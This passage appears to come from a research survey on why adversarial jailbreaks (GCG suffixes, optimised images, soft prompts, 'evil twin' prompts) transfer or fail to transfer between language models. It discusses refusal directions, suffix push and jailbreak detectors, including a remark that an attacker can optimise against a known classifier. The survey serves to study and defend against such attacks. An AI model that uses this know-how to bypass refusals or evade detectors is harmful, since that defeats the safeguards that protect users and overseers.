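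Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, provide a more direct comparison, because they optimised pictures and text on the same source model and used the same judges. The source was Chameleon 7B, which turns pictures into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and reads them together with text tokens. That conversion has no useful gradient, so the researchers trained a smooth substitute for it, in two versions. One produces embeddings directly, and the other produces a weighted mixture of tokens. These are the success rates on 80 new requests for attacks optimised on ten others:

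| Attack | Chameleon 7B (source) | Chameleon 30B | LLaVA 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Picture, embedding version | 72.5% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Picture, token version | 53.8% | 0% | 10.0% |
| GCG text | 50.0% | 6.3% | 41.3% |

Text was the weakest of the three attacks on the source model but the only one that transferred to LLaVA. The pictures raised the success rate there from 8.8% with no attack to 10.0%, a difference of one request. Text did not transfer consistently, however, and a GCG attack optimised on 20 requests instead of ten reached only 7.5% on LLaVA, below the rate with no attack.

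The embedding version's failure on other models is weaker evidence about transfer than the token version's, because its pictures didn't work even on their own model in normal use. In a separate test with one picture per request, pictures from the embedding version succeeded on 70% of requests with the smooth substitute in place, but on none with Chameleon 7B's normal conversion. Pictures from the token version still succeeded on 47.5% of requests with the normal conversion.

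### Is a picture data or a representation?

Gupta and colleagues explain these results by treating text as a VLM's data and a picture as closer to a change in its internal vectors. They compare it to a brain implant. The comparison has some basis, since the language component receives only the projector's output vectors, not the pixels. Each VLM has its own trained projector, so the same picture reaches two language models as different vectors.

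But a picture also fits the paper's definition of data, because every VLM receives it as an input. The same researchers classed changes to a picture's pixels as a data-space attack when the target was an image classifier. If they can move an attack to the other category after it fails, the hypothesis becomes hard to refute.

The proof suggests that transfer can be explained without the two categories. It depends on whether two models respond similarly to what the attacker changes. Language models have all learned from similar text and respond similarly to much of it. Projectors learn from far fewer examples, and nothing trains them to produce similar outputs for images that look like coloured noise. On this view, image jailbreaks fail to transfer because VLMs process such images differently, and unusual text can fail for the same reason.

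Schaeffer and colleagues found evidence that the projector matters. They compared VLMs that began training with identical components. In one kind, the projector and the language model were trained together from the start, while in the other, the projector was trained alone first. Images optimised on the first kind never transferred to the second, even when the researchers used eight closely related models as sources. The early training had in effect given the second kind a different projector.

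These failures don't rule out transfer, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that transferable image attacks may exist. Gupta and colleagues list several studies that reported some transfer, using images that had a visible meaning, attacks that only made the output more toxic, or attacks fitted to a single goal rather than to any request. *FORCE* (2025) proposes a method for making visual jailbreaks transfer.

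### When changes to vectors do transfer

If mismatched coordinates cause the failures, soft prompts should transfer between models whose coordinates match. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 13 versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They fine-tuned the original on each of three datasets separately and saved a version every 200 steps, up to 800. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these versions, and many worked as well on the receiving model as on the source. For the same text, the hidden representations of any two versions pointed in nearly the same direction (average cosine similarity above 0.9), while those of independently developed models were almost unrelated (below 0.05).

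Results for pictures were similar. Schaeffer and colleagues tested transfer between vision-language models that shared their starting components but differed slightly in later training. Claude 3 Opus scored how helpful and harmful the responses were.

| Receiving model | Without attack | With the transferred picture | Source model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same start, additional training data | about 15% | 40–60% | about 87.5% |
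| Same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% | about 87.5% |

Training a single model further was thus enough to remove most of a picture's effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised a picture on eight models closely related to a target model, it worked almost as well as a direct attack, except on the model with the separately trained projector.

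However, eight hundred steps of fine-tuning also leave a model's behaviour largely the same, so these experiments can't separate the effect of similar vectors from that of similar behaviour. A test could separate them by shuffling the order of the numbers in all of a model's vectors and rearranging its weights to match. The shuffled copy would answer every text as before, but a soft prompt made for the original would have its numbers in the wrong places. Gupta and colleagues mention random permutations of weights as a possible defence. This could stop attacks prepared on another copy, but not an attacker who has the shuffled model's weights and can optimise against them directly.

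The last experiment on VLMs skipped the projector by optimising the vectors that enter the language component instead of the pixels, and these attacks did transfer. No pair of VLMs had similar representations of pictures just after the projector. Similarity appeared only in the final layer, between VLMs with the same language component. These measurements contradict the paper's abstract, which attributes the transfer to VLMs whose representations are sufficiently aligned just after the projector. A better explanation is that the attack bypassed the part of the VLMs that differed and acted on closely related language models.

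### Translating the vectors first

The proof implies that an attacker who knows how two models' coordinates correspond can transfer a vector between them without loss. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with harmless targets in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*. They used three models that read text prompts: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates pictures; OWL-v2, which locates objects in them; and a version of CLIP, which classifies them. For each model, they optimised the embedding of a made-up word until it represented a concept shown in eight example pictures, such as a particular dog. They produced 4,800 embeddings covering 40 concepts.

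To move an embedding between models, they fitted a linear map on more than 40,000 words in both models' vocabularies. The map brings each word's embedding in one model as close as possible to the same word's embedding in the other, so it corresponds to Q⁻¹ in the proof.

The map worked well for ordinary words. Trabucco and colleagues left the names of the test concepts out of the fitting, and the translated embeddings of those names still performed nearly as well as the receiving model's own. Optimised embeddings lost much of their effect. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models*, an earlier account of the research, give the best result in each direction, as a share of what an embedding optimised on the receiving model achieved:

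| Source task | To generation | To detection | To classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | – | 28% | 59% |
| Detection | 30% | – | 26% |
| Classification | 84% | 28% | – |

These are the best results across four datasets, so typical results were worse. The 84% came from common object categories. When the target was one particular object, embeddings moved from classification to generation lost the details that distinguished it.

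The researchers could also confine the search to the immediate neighbourhood of an unrelated word and still get full performance on the source model. One optimised embedding lay closest to "cat" but made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Another started from "strawberry" and was optimised to produce a sombrero. When the researchers used only the early layers of the text encoder, the model drew strawberries, and the sombrero appeared only once they included the final layers. The embedding apparently relied on details of the final layers, which another model may not share.

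This counts against mismatched coordinates as the full explanation, because ordinary words survived a map that corrected for them, while optimised embeddings mostly didn't. But the map was approximate. The optimised part of an embedding could be a shift of less than half the distance to the nearest other word, and an error of that size in the map would erase it while leaving an ordinary word recognisable. The three models also perform different tasks, which could reduce transfer by itself. Trabucco and colleagues cite earlier research in which some soft prompts transferred between language models with the same architecture but different weights.

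### Too much freedom as a rival explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks also fail to transfer because an optimiser with enough freedom can find an attack that fits only the peculiarities of its source models. They estimate that a GCG suffix can take at most about 10¹⁰⁰ forms, whereas one of their images can take roughly 10 to the power of two million. A soft prompt of 80 vectors with 4,096 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, can take about 10 to the power of 1.6 million, so it gives the optimiser a degree of freedom much closer to an image's than to a suffix's.

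Most comparisons between text and vectors therefore change two things at once, since attacks on vectors also have far more freedom. The image classifiers help separate the two. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, which gives a pixel attack much more freedom than a 20-token suffix, yet the pixel attacks transferred. So freedom alone doesn't prevent transfer, although it may make transfer less likely when models already respond differently.

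The simplest way to hold the optimiser's freedom constant would be to test the same suffix in two forms, which none of these studies did. A researcher could take a 20-token suffix that transfers as text and give it to a receiving model of the same width as the source model, first as text and then as the source model's embeddings for those tokens. The optimiser would have had the same choices in both cases, so if the text worked and the embeddings failed, the cause would have to be the change of coordinates.

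## Optimised prompts in a model trained only on children's stories

Suffixes that look like gibberish sometimes work on a model that was not used to produce them, so something in the text must affect both models. Identifying it is hard in a large chat model, whose training text covers much of the web and whose vocabulary includes fragments of code and of many languages. Researchers have therefore also studied optimised prompts in a much simpler model, trained only on stories for small children.

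### Stories for three-year-olds

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked why small language models, with about 125 million parameters, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words, even after long training on web text. The cause could be the models' size, or that web text covers too many subjects for a small model to learn. To separate these explanations, Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands.

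The main difficulty was getting varied stories, because a model given the same request many times keeps producing much the same story. Eldan and Li drew up a list of about 1,500 basic words and put a random verb, noun and adjective from it in each request. Requests could also include features such as dialogue or a bad ending. For the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until the thunder makes the roof collapse.

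Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write several paragraphs of nearly grammatical English from these stories. GPT-4 graded their completions of unfinished stories out of 10:

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency with the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story model, 64 numbers per embedding, 12 layers | 6.19 | 4.84 | 4.75 |
| Story model, 256 numbers, 12 layers | 7.80 | 6.66 | 8.38 |
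| Story model, 768 numbers, 8 layers | 8.62 | 7.02 | 9.34 |
| GPT-2 Large, 774 million parameters | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

The comparison with GPT-2 favours the story models because the test uses only children's stories, the one kind of text they were trained on. GPT-4 also helped to write their training stories, so its judgements may be biased towards their style. But the sample outputs support the main result. In one prompt, Lily's mother says no to a dog, "so instead she asked". A story model with 33 million parameters continued "her dad for a cat", while one with 2.5 million had Lily ask her mother for a dog again.

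Story models are useful for research because one graphics card can train any of the smaller ones in 30 hours or less. A researcher can train many copies, change one thing at a time and know exactly what text each copy learned from. Eldan and Li also found story models easier to interpret than larger models. For example, some neurons responded mainly to words with the same role in a sentence.

### Evil twins and KL divergence

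Many different answers would count as a successful jailbreak. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, set a much stricter goal, which was to find unreadable prompts that make a model respond just as it would to a given readable prompt. They called these prompts evil twins. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", their search on Vicuna 7B returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno".

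They measured the difference between two prompts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P(x) be the probability of output x after the readable prompt and Q(x) its probability after the twin. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs and the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model can continue "The soup needs more" only with "salt", at a probability of 0.8, or "time", at 0.2. If another prompt gives each word a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.

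| Probabilities after the other prompt | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| salt 0.8, time 0.2 | 0 |
| salt 0.7, time 0.3 | 0.026 |
| salt 0.5, time 0.5 | 0.193 |
| salt 0.99, time 0.01 | 0.429 |

The last prompt still favours "salt" but scores worst, because "time", which should appear once in five attempts, almost never does. The order of the two prompts also affects the score, and exchanging P and Q in the third row gives 0.223 instead of 0.193.

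Real outputs are whole replies, and there are far too many to list. Melamed and colleagues therefore sampled 100 replies d₁, d₂ and so on to the readable prompt and averaged over those:

KL ≈ (1/n) × Σ [log P(dᵢ) − log Q(dᵢ)]

The first term doesn't depend on the twin, so minimising the divergence means making the sampled replies as probable as possible. This is the usual loss with 100 target texts instead of one, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) can minimise it by swapping tokens.

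The soil twin had a divergence of 3.7. Given the sampled replies, GPT-4 suggested the prompt "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. A typical reply was about 40 times less probable after the twin than after the original (e^3.7 ≈ 40), and more than 200 million times less probable after GPT-4's prompt. Spread over a reply of 100 tokens, these factors come to only about 1.04 and 1.21 per token.

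A low divergence shows that the replies match closely, but the prompts can still differ in meaning. GPT-4's question leaves out "two" and mentions a garden, and either change could alter the length and details of every reply. A person would still find GPT-4's question much closer in meaning to the original than the twin is.

Melamed and colleagues repeated the search for 100 instructions. When GCG started from GPT-4's suggestions, its prompts beat GPT-4's in 92% of comparisons, but when it started from arbitrary tokens, they won only 54%. The researchers also tried to make the twins more readable, either by rewarding fluency or by removing nearly half of the vocabulary and keeping mainly pieces of English words. Neither change brought the twins closer to the originals.

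### Where the twins worked

To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues sent 100 twins found on Vicuna 7B to other models as text. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original prompt faithfully, partly or not at all.

| Model | Faithfully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (source) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 64 | 27 | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 64 | 28 | 7 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 64 | 27 | 8 |
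| OpenHermes 2.5 | 71 | 24 | 5 |
| OpenHermes 13B | 53 | 19 | 28 |
| Mistral Tiny | 53 | 22 | 24 |
| Mistral Small | 67 | 12 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium | 54 | 30 | 16 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Gemini Pro gave more faithful answers than the source model, Vicuna. This is easier to explain if a capable model can guess the request from the remaining readable words than if the twins exploit peculiarities of Vicuna. The soil twin, for example, still contains "aerate soil" and "ways". All the twins in this test started from GPT-4's readable suggestions, and many kept some of those words. Sending each model only the readable words from each twin would have shown whether the rest of the string contributed anything. Without that control, the table shows that half-readable text transfers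 well, but not that gibberish does.

Meade and colleagues found that jailbreak suffixes optimised on Vicuna 7B almost never worked on Llama 2 7B Chat. The twins came from the same source model and optimiser, yet Llama 2 answered 64 of 100 faithfully. Llama 2 can therefore respond sensibly to strange text optimised on Vicuna, at least when some of it is readable and the request is harmless. This suggests that the suffixes failed mainly because of Llama 2's safety training, not because Llama 2 processes such text in a completely different way.

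Melamed and colleagues also tested transfer between Pythia models of different sizes, whose developers trained them on the same text in the same order. They used 100 ordinary sentences and started the search from arbitrary tokens, so GPT-4's wording couldn't help. These are the average divergences for three of the seven sizes:

| Twin optimised on | Tested on 70M | Tested on 410M | Tested on 6.9B |
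|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 13.3 | 22.9 | 28.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 16.7 | 16.2 | 22.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 18.0 | 20.9 | 19.7 |

They concluded that twins transfer very well from large models to small ones but worse in the other direction. They measured transfer by dividing the divergence on the receiving model by the divergence on the source model, so a lower ratio means better transfer. The average divergences give a ratio of about 2.1 from the smallest model to the largest (28.5/13.3) and 0.9 from the largest to the smallest (18.0/19.7).

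But the search also worked less well on large models, where twins had a higher divergence even on the model they were optimised on. Dividing by the source model's figure therefore makes upward transfer look worse and downward transfer look better. It is fairer to divide by the figure for twins optimised on the receiving model, which gives ratios of 1.44 upwards (28.5/19.7) and 1.35 downwards (18.0/13.3). By this measure, direction makes little difference, and transfer mostly gets worse as the gap in size grows.

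### Fillers, key tokens and the last token

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined which parts of such prompts matter in six models from the Pythia and OLMo families. For each model, they recorded how it continued passages from Wikipedia, then used a version of GCG to find ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. Their main results concern 208 such prompts for Pythia 6.9B.

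They first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar items made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the tokens that remained. Some of the gibberish is padding, because the optimiser has to fill all ten positions even when fewer tokens would produce the same continuation.

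Next they replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of substitutes was 303 but the median was 15, so a minority of tokens had very many. Rakotonirina and colleagues call these tokens fillers, because the position must hold a token but many unrelated ones work. Key tokens have few substitutes, and those tend to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

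Some replacements changed the continuation in a way that made sense. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". This pattern wasn't strong overall. Among replacements that changed a single word of the continuation, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word in 59% of cases, while the token it replaced was closer to the new word in 48%.

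Rakotonirina and colleagues could almost never delete or replace the last token of a prompt. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training text, but the last token and the first token of the continuation formed pairs about as common as those in ordinary writing. The end of the prompt therefore leads naturally into the output, even when the rest is nonsense.

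Ordinary text gave similar results. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten more than 99.5% of the Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, removing 61% of the tokens on average. The passages were about four times as long as the optimised prompts, so there were more tokens to remove. Still, much of a prompt can clearly have no effect on the continuation even when the prompt isn't gibberish.

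This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Melamed and colleagues. When they replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text, the outputs changed more for twins than for readable prompts, and in several models nearly every token had an effect. But the marker is an unusual substitute, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of common ones. Melamed and colleagues also measured the change with KL divergence, which picks up small shifts in probability even when the most likely continuation stays the same. A token can therefore affect the distribution slightly without changing the one continuation that Rakotonirina and colleagues checked.

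They also cite earlier research by Rakotonirina and others, which found that the optimised prompts that transferred best contained more English words and depended less on word order. This fits the explanation that readable text left in the prompts accounts for much of their transfer between models.

### A story model that reads whole words

Word fragments complicate this kind of analysis because it is hard to say what a piece like "ierno" contributes. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, avoided fragments by training a model on TinyStories with a tokenizer that treats each word as one token. The model has six layers, 512 numbers per embedding and a vocabulary of 46,137 tokens. The researchers used GCG to search for twins of 5,000 prompts and kept the 2,043 whose divergence from the original was at most 10. They did the same with 17 other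 open models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept between 532 and 1,156 of 1,200 twins for each. The analysis therefore covers only the more successful searches, which were a minority for the story model.

The twins were unreadable even though they were made of whole words. For example, the twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz". Word fragments therefore can't be the only reason other models' twins look strange.

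To find out which tokens matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. The score of token i is

sᵢ = KL(p ‖ p without token i)

where each side stands for the model's outputs after that prompt. The three highest scores for the sentence about Tom and its twin were:

| Prompt | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | full stop, 14.80 | "Tom", 7.65 | "played", 2.13 |
| Twin | full stop, 16.23 | "Bee", 2.75 | "dancers", 0.74 |

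In all the models, one token typically had a far greater effect than the rest. This token was most often a punctuation mark in the base models and a noun in the chat versions. When tokens were ranked by effect, nouns were the most common type at every lower rank in both. Readable prompts showed a similar pattern.

The full stop probably scores so high because removing it makes the model continue the old sentence instead of starting a new one, which changes almost every possible output. A high score may therefore reflect grammar more than content. A low score can also mislead. If two words in a prompt have the same effect, removing either one changes little, although removing both might change a lot.

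### Are rare words the secret?

Twins also use a wider range of tokens than readable prompts. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy, which is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ divided by its highest possible value, where pᵢ is token i's share of all tokens. If a set of prompts uses four words equally often, the result is 1. If one word makes up 70% and the other three 10% each, it is 0.68.

| Model | Readable prompts | Twins |
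|---|---|---|
| Story model | 0.710 | 0.897 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.799 | 0.934 |

The researchers also had the training text for these two models, and they found that the twins relied more on words that are rare in it. They suggest that the models have learned less about rare tokens, as with Rumbelow and Watkins's glitch tokens, and that these tokens may therefore give the optimiser a stronger signal.

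But the rare words in the twins may come from the story model's vocabulary rather than from optimisation. The vocabulary is about 30 times as large as the list of basic words behind the stories, so most of its entries must be rare. GCG can pick any of them, and it starts from arbitrary tokens. Words drawn at random from this vocabulary would also be mostly rare, and their normalised entropy would be close to 1. The comparison with readable prompts shows only that twins are unlike ordinary writing. To show that optimisation favours rare words, one would have to compare the twins with random draws or with the swaps that GCG tried and rejected.

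### Easy to detect, but no separate mechanism

Melamed, McCabe and Huang then took the models' hidden representations at the last token after each layer and found the numbers in them whose averages differed most between twins and readable prompts. A simple classifier using only a few of these numbers distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy.

As a check, the researchers used the same procedure to compare two groups of readable prompts, and to compare readable prompts with randomly generated ones. Accuracy was near chance in both cases. The second result is surprising because random strings should look even less like English than twins do. If the randomly generated prompts were random strings, the classifier must have detected something more specific in the twins than a lack of resemblance to English.

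The researchers expected twins to be more fragile internally, since earlier work had found them more sensitive than readable prompts to changes in their tokens. They set the numbers that most distinguished twins from readable prompts to zero and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. This had a much larger effect than zeroing random numbers, but in most layers it affected readable prompts about as much as twins, which contradicted the hypothesis. Although these numbers distinguish twins from readable prompts, both kinds of prompt therefore depend on them to a similar degree.

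The researchers also compared a prompt with its twin at each layer. They converted the hidden representation after each layer into next-token probabilities, as a model normally does only at the end, and computed the KL divergence between the prompt's probabilities and the twin's. In the chat versions, the two sets of probabilities were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again in the last few. In base models they tended to differ more from the start, but they also converged at the end. This pattern is to be expected, because the optimiser rewards only the final output.

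The late convergence may depend on details of the source model's last layers, so it could make transfer less likely. *Demystifying optimized prompts* runs each twin only on the model that produced it and leaves transfer to future work.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that a classifier of this kind could detect optimised jailbreaks before the model has finished processing them. However, their examples are twins of ordinary prompts, while a jailbreak usually combines a readable request with an unreadable suffix, so the classifier might do worse on such mixtures. An attacker who had the classifier could also add its score to the loss and search for suffixes it misses.

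### From story prompts to jailbreaks

An evil twin makes a model do what it already does in response to another prompt, whereas a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal. The story models described here have had no safety training, so a prompt optimised to make one write about thunder would not bypass a refusal. A story model also could not give dangerous instructions that were never in its training text.

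The story model's vocabulary also complicates transfer. A suffix from Vicuna may contain code symbols and pieces of foreign words, for which a whole-word story tokenizer has no entries, so the model would receive something quite different from what the attacker typed. Text from the story model can be given to other models, since ordinary tokenizers accept any English word. But they may split "Squeak" into two or three tokens, and the receiving model then gets a different number and arrangement of vectors from the same text.

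Searches of research papers and forums found no test of whether jailbreaks transfer to or from story-trained models, although one may exist. Jailbreak tests on small models have used general-purpose models. The smallest of the 59 models in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* has 135 million parameters, several times as many as most of the story models.

### What a fair test would need

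A fair test would first need a story model that refuses something. Eldan and Li made a version of their dataset, TinyStories-Instruct, in which each story follows instructions such as words to include or a short plot summary. A researcher could train a model on this version and then teach it to refuse stories about dragons. The refusal would be real even though the subject is harmless, and the researcher could test the original model to confirm that it could already write about dragons. The model would need at least two layers, because Eldan and Li's one-layer models followed instructions poorly.

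*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* is a precedent. It used artificial instructions, generated by fixed rules, to control exactly how a jailbreak differed from the inputs used in safety training, and then checked its findings on Llama models where possible.

The story model might learn only to refuse any request containing the word "dragon". We would learn little about chat models from a suffix that defeated such a rule. Some of the test requests should therefore describe a dragon without naming it, for example in the plot summary, and the model should refuse those too.

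The receiving models could then differ from the source model in a few controlled ways:

| Receiving model | What differs from the source model |
|---|---|
| Same story model, with the refusal training repeated | The refusal training |
| New story model with the same stories and tokenizer | All the weights, including the embeddings |
| New story model with a whole-word tokenizer | The weights and the way text becomes tokens |
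| General chat model that also refuses dragon stories | Training text, size, tokenizer and weights |

If a suffix worked on the second model but not on the third, for instance, the tokenizer would be the likely cause. The researcher should test transfer in both directions, because a general model can process a suffix made of story words more easily than the story model can process a suffix from a general model. When the tokenizers differ, the researcher should also report how many tokens each model received and whether any were unknown.

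A failure to transfer means little unless the attack works well on its source model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) reports that transfer depends on both the jailbreak's strength on the source model and the similarity between the two models' representations, so a fair test should measure both. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) links successful transfer to a shift away from the receiving model's refusal direction. This is another reason to use models that refuse, because a model that doesn't refuse has no such direction to measure.

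Each model should also receive the unaltered requests, the requests with random words added, and the requests with only the readable words of the suffix, with the same number of attempts for each. The evil-twin experiment lacked only the last of these controls. If the readable words worked as well as the whole suffix, the optimiser would have found a hint about the request rather than a weakness the models share.

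Judging success would be easier than with real jailbreaks. A response would count only if it told a coherent story about a dragon, and a person or a model such as GPT-4 could check that without assessing whether the content was dangerous. Story models also need little compute to generate text, so large samples are practical. With a true success rate of 50%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 10 percentage points in a sample of 25 requests, but by only about 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000.

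## What predicts transfer: the refusal direction and the similarity of models

A suffix that works on one model can fail on a closely related one, and a suffix found for one request can work on many others. To find out what predicts success, researchers have measured how a suffix changes the vectors inside the model that receives it, and how similar that model is to the one used to find the suffix.

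### Computing a refusal direction

A refusal direction is a chat model's average hidden representation of harmful requests minus its average for harmless ones, both taken at a given layer and token position. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed refusal directions this way in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

Suppose a kitchen assistant that refuses peanut recipes has only two numbers in each hidden representation.

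| Request | Representation | Score along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut soup | (4, 5) | 32 |
| Peanut sauce | (6, 7) | 46 |
| **Average of refused requests** | **(5, 6)** | **39** |
| Tomato soup | (1, 3) | 15 |
| Bread | (3, 1) | 13 |
| **Average of answered requests** | **(2, 2)** | **14** |

The refusal direction is r = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). A request's score is a · r, where a is its representation. For peanut soup, a = (4, 5), so the score is 4 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 32.

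A difference between averages could reflect anything that distinguishes the two sets of requests, such as their length. Arditi and colleagues therefore computed many candidates, from different layers and token positions, and kept the one that did best in a practical test. Removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, and the model's behaviour otherwise had to change as little as possible. To remove a direction, one subtracts the part of the representation that lies along it:

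a − (a · r / ‖r‖²) × r

For peanut sauce, this gives (6, 7) − (46/25) × (3, 4) = (0.48, −0.36), which has a score of zero. The test shows that the direction affects refusal, whereas the averages show only that the two kinds of request differ.

Researchers still use this method. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) starts from such a direction and looks for the few attention and MLP components that produce it.

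Each model has its own refusal direction in its own coordinates, but the same suffix can lower the score in two models even when their refusal directions look completely different.

### Three measurements on 990,000 pairs

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (first published in October 2025, revised in 2026), tests whether such measurements are related to transfer. The researchers used GCG to find 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They paired every suffix with the 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. A language model judged the responses, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its labels agreed with 98.65% of them.

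They measured three things:

- **Refusal connectivity** is the request's score along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- **Suffix push** is the amount by which the suffix lowers that score.
- **Orthogonal shift** is the distance the suffix moves the representation at right angles to the refusal direction.

In the kitchen example, the request for peanut sauce has a refusal connectivity of 46. Three imaginary suffixes could change it as follows:

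| Suffix | New representation | New score | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 21 | 25 | 0 |
| B | (10, 4) | 46 | 0 | 5 |
| C | (7, 0) | 21 | 25 | 5 |

Suffix A moves the request's representation straight back towards those of requests the model answers. Suffix B moves it just as far, but without changing its score. Suffix C combines the two kinds of movement.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each measurement relates to the odds of a successful jailbreak. They analysed each measurement alone and then all three together. In the next table, raising a measurement by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e to the power of its coefficient. A coefficient of 2.59 multiplies the odds by about 13, which would raise a 1% chance of success to about 12%. The last column covers suffixes found on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen.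 Results marked "n.s." are ones that chance could easily explain.

| Measurement | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 | – |
| Suffix push, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) | – |
| Refusal connectivity, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) | −1.26 |
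| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 | – |
| Orthogonal shift, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the most consistent predictor of transfer. Orthogonal shift seems to predict transfer when analysed alone, but its coefficient shrinks or changes sign once the analysis includes the other two predictors, so much of its apparent effect probably comes from suffixes that also have a strong push.

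Refusal connectivity is harder to interpret, because on its own it predicts success only for Vicuna. A simple explanation is that success depends mainly on the final score, which equals refusal connectivity minus suffix push. Requests that start with a high score may also get pushed further, so the starting score alone would predict little. When the analysis holds the push constant, a higher starting score means a higher final score, so the coefficient for refusal connectivity turns negative. That coefficient should also be largest for Vicuna, whose requests have the most varied starting scores. The first two predictors may therefore be parts of a single predictor, the final score.

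The three measurements and their interactions account for 69% of the variation in outcomes for Qwen, 59% for Llama 2, 50% for Vicuna and 19% for Llama 3.2. The researchers computed the push from the same request and suffix whose outcome they were predicting, just before the model began its answer, so these figures don't show that anyone could predict transfer this accurately in advance. The push is more like an early sign of success than a property that one could determine from the suffix alone. Someone who can measure it can usually also run the model and see whether it refuses.

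### Transfer between models, and between similar requests

The evidence on cross-model transfer is much more limited, because it comes from one pair of models and 9,900 pairings in each direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and the results from Llama to Qwen resembled those within Qwen. From Qwen to Llama, so few suffixes worked that none of the three measurements had a significant effect. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned of the two, so its suffixes may have had to overcome a stronger refusal. But the models also differ in size and developer, and one pair isn't enough to tell which difference matters.

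Some suffixes worked on many requests, and some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes. A suffix could fail on the request it was made for but work on others. The researchers tested whether suffixes transfer better between requests with similar meanings. For example, a suffix found for peanut soup might work better on peanut stew than on peanut brittle. They measured similarity of meaning with the attacked model's own representations and with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.

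| Similarity measured with | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked model | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| A separate sentence model | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

All eight coefficients are statistically significant, but with 990,000 observations even a tiny effect can be significant. The largest roughly doubles the odds (e^0.65 ≈ 1.9), and similarity of meaning never explains more than 4.8% of the variation. This helps explain why suffixes found for one set of harmful requests can work on quite different ones. If the suffix mainly lowers the refusal score, the subject of the request needn't matter much.

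### Changing the request or the suffix on purpose

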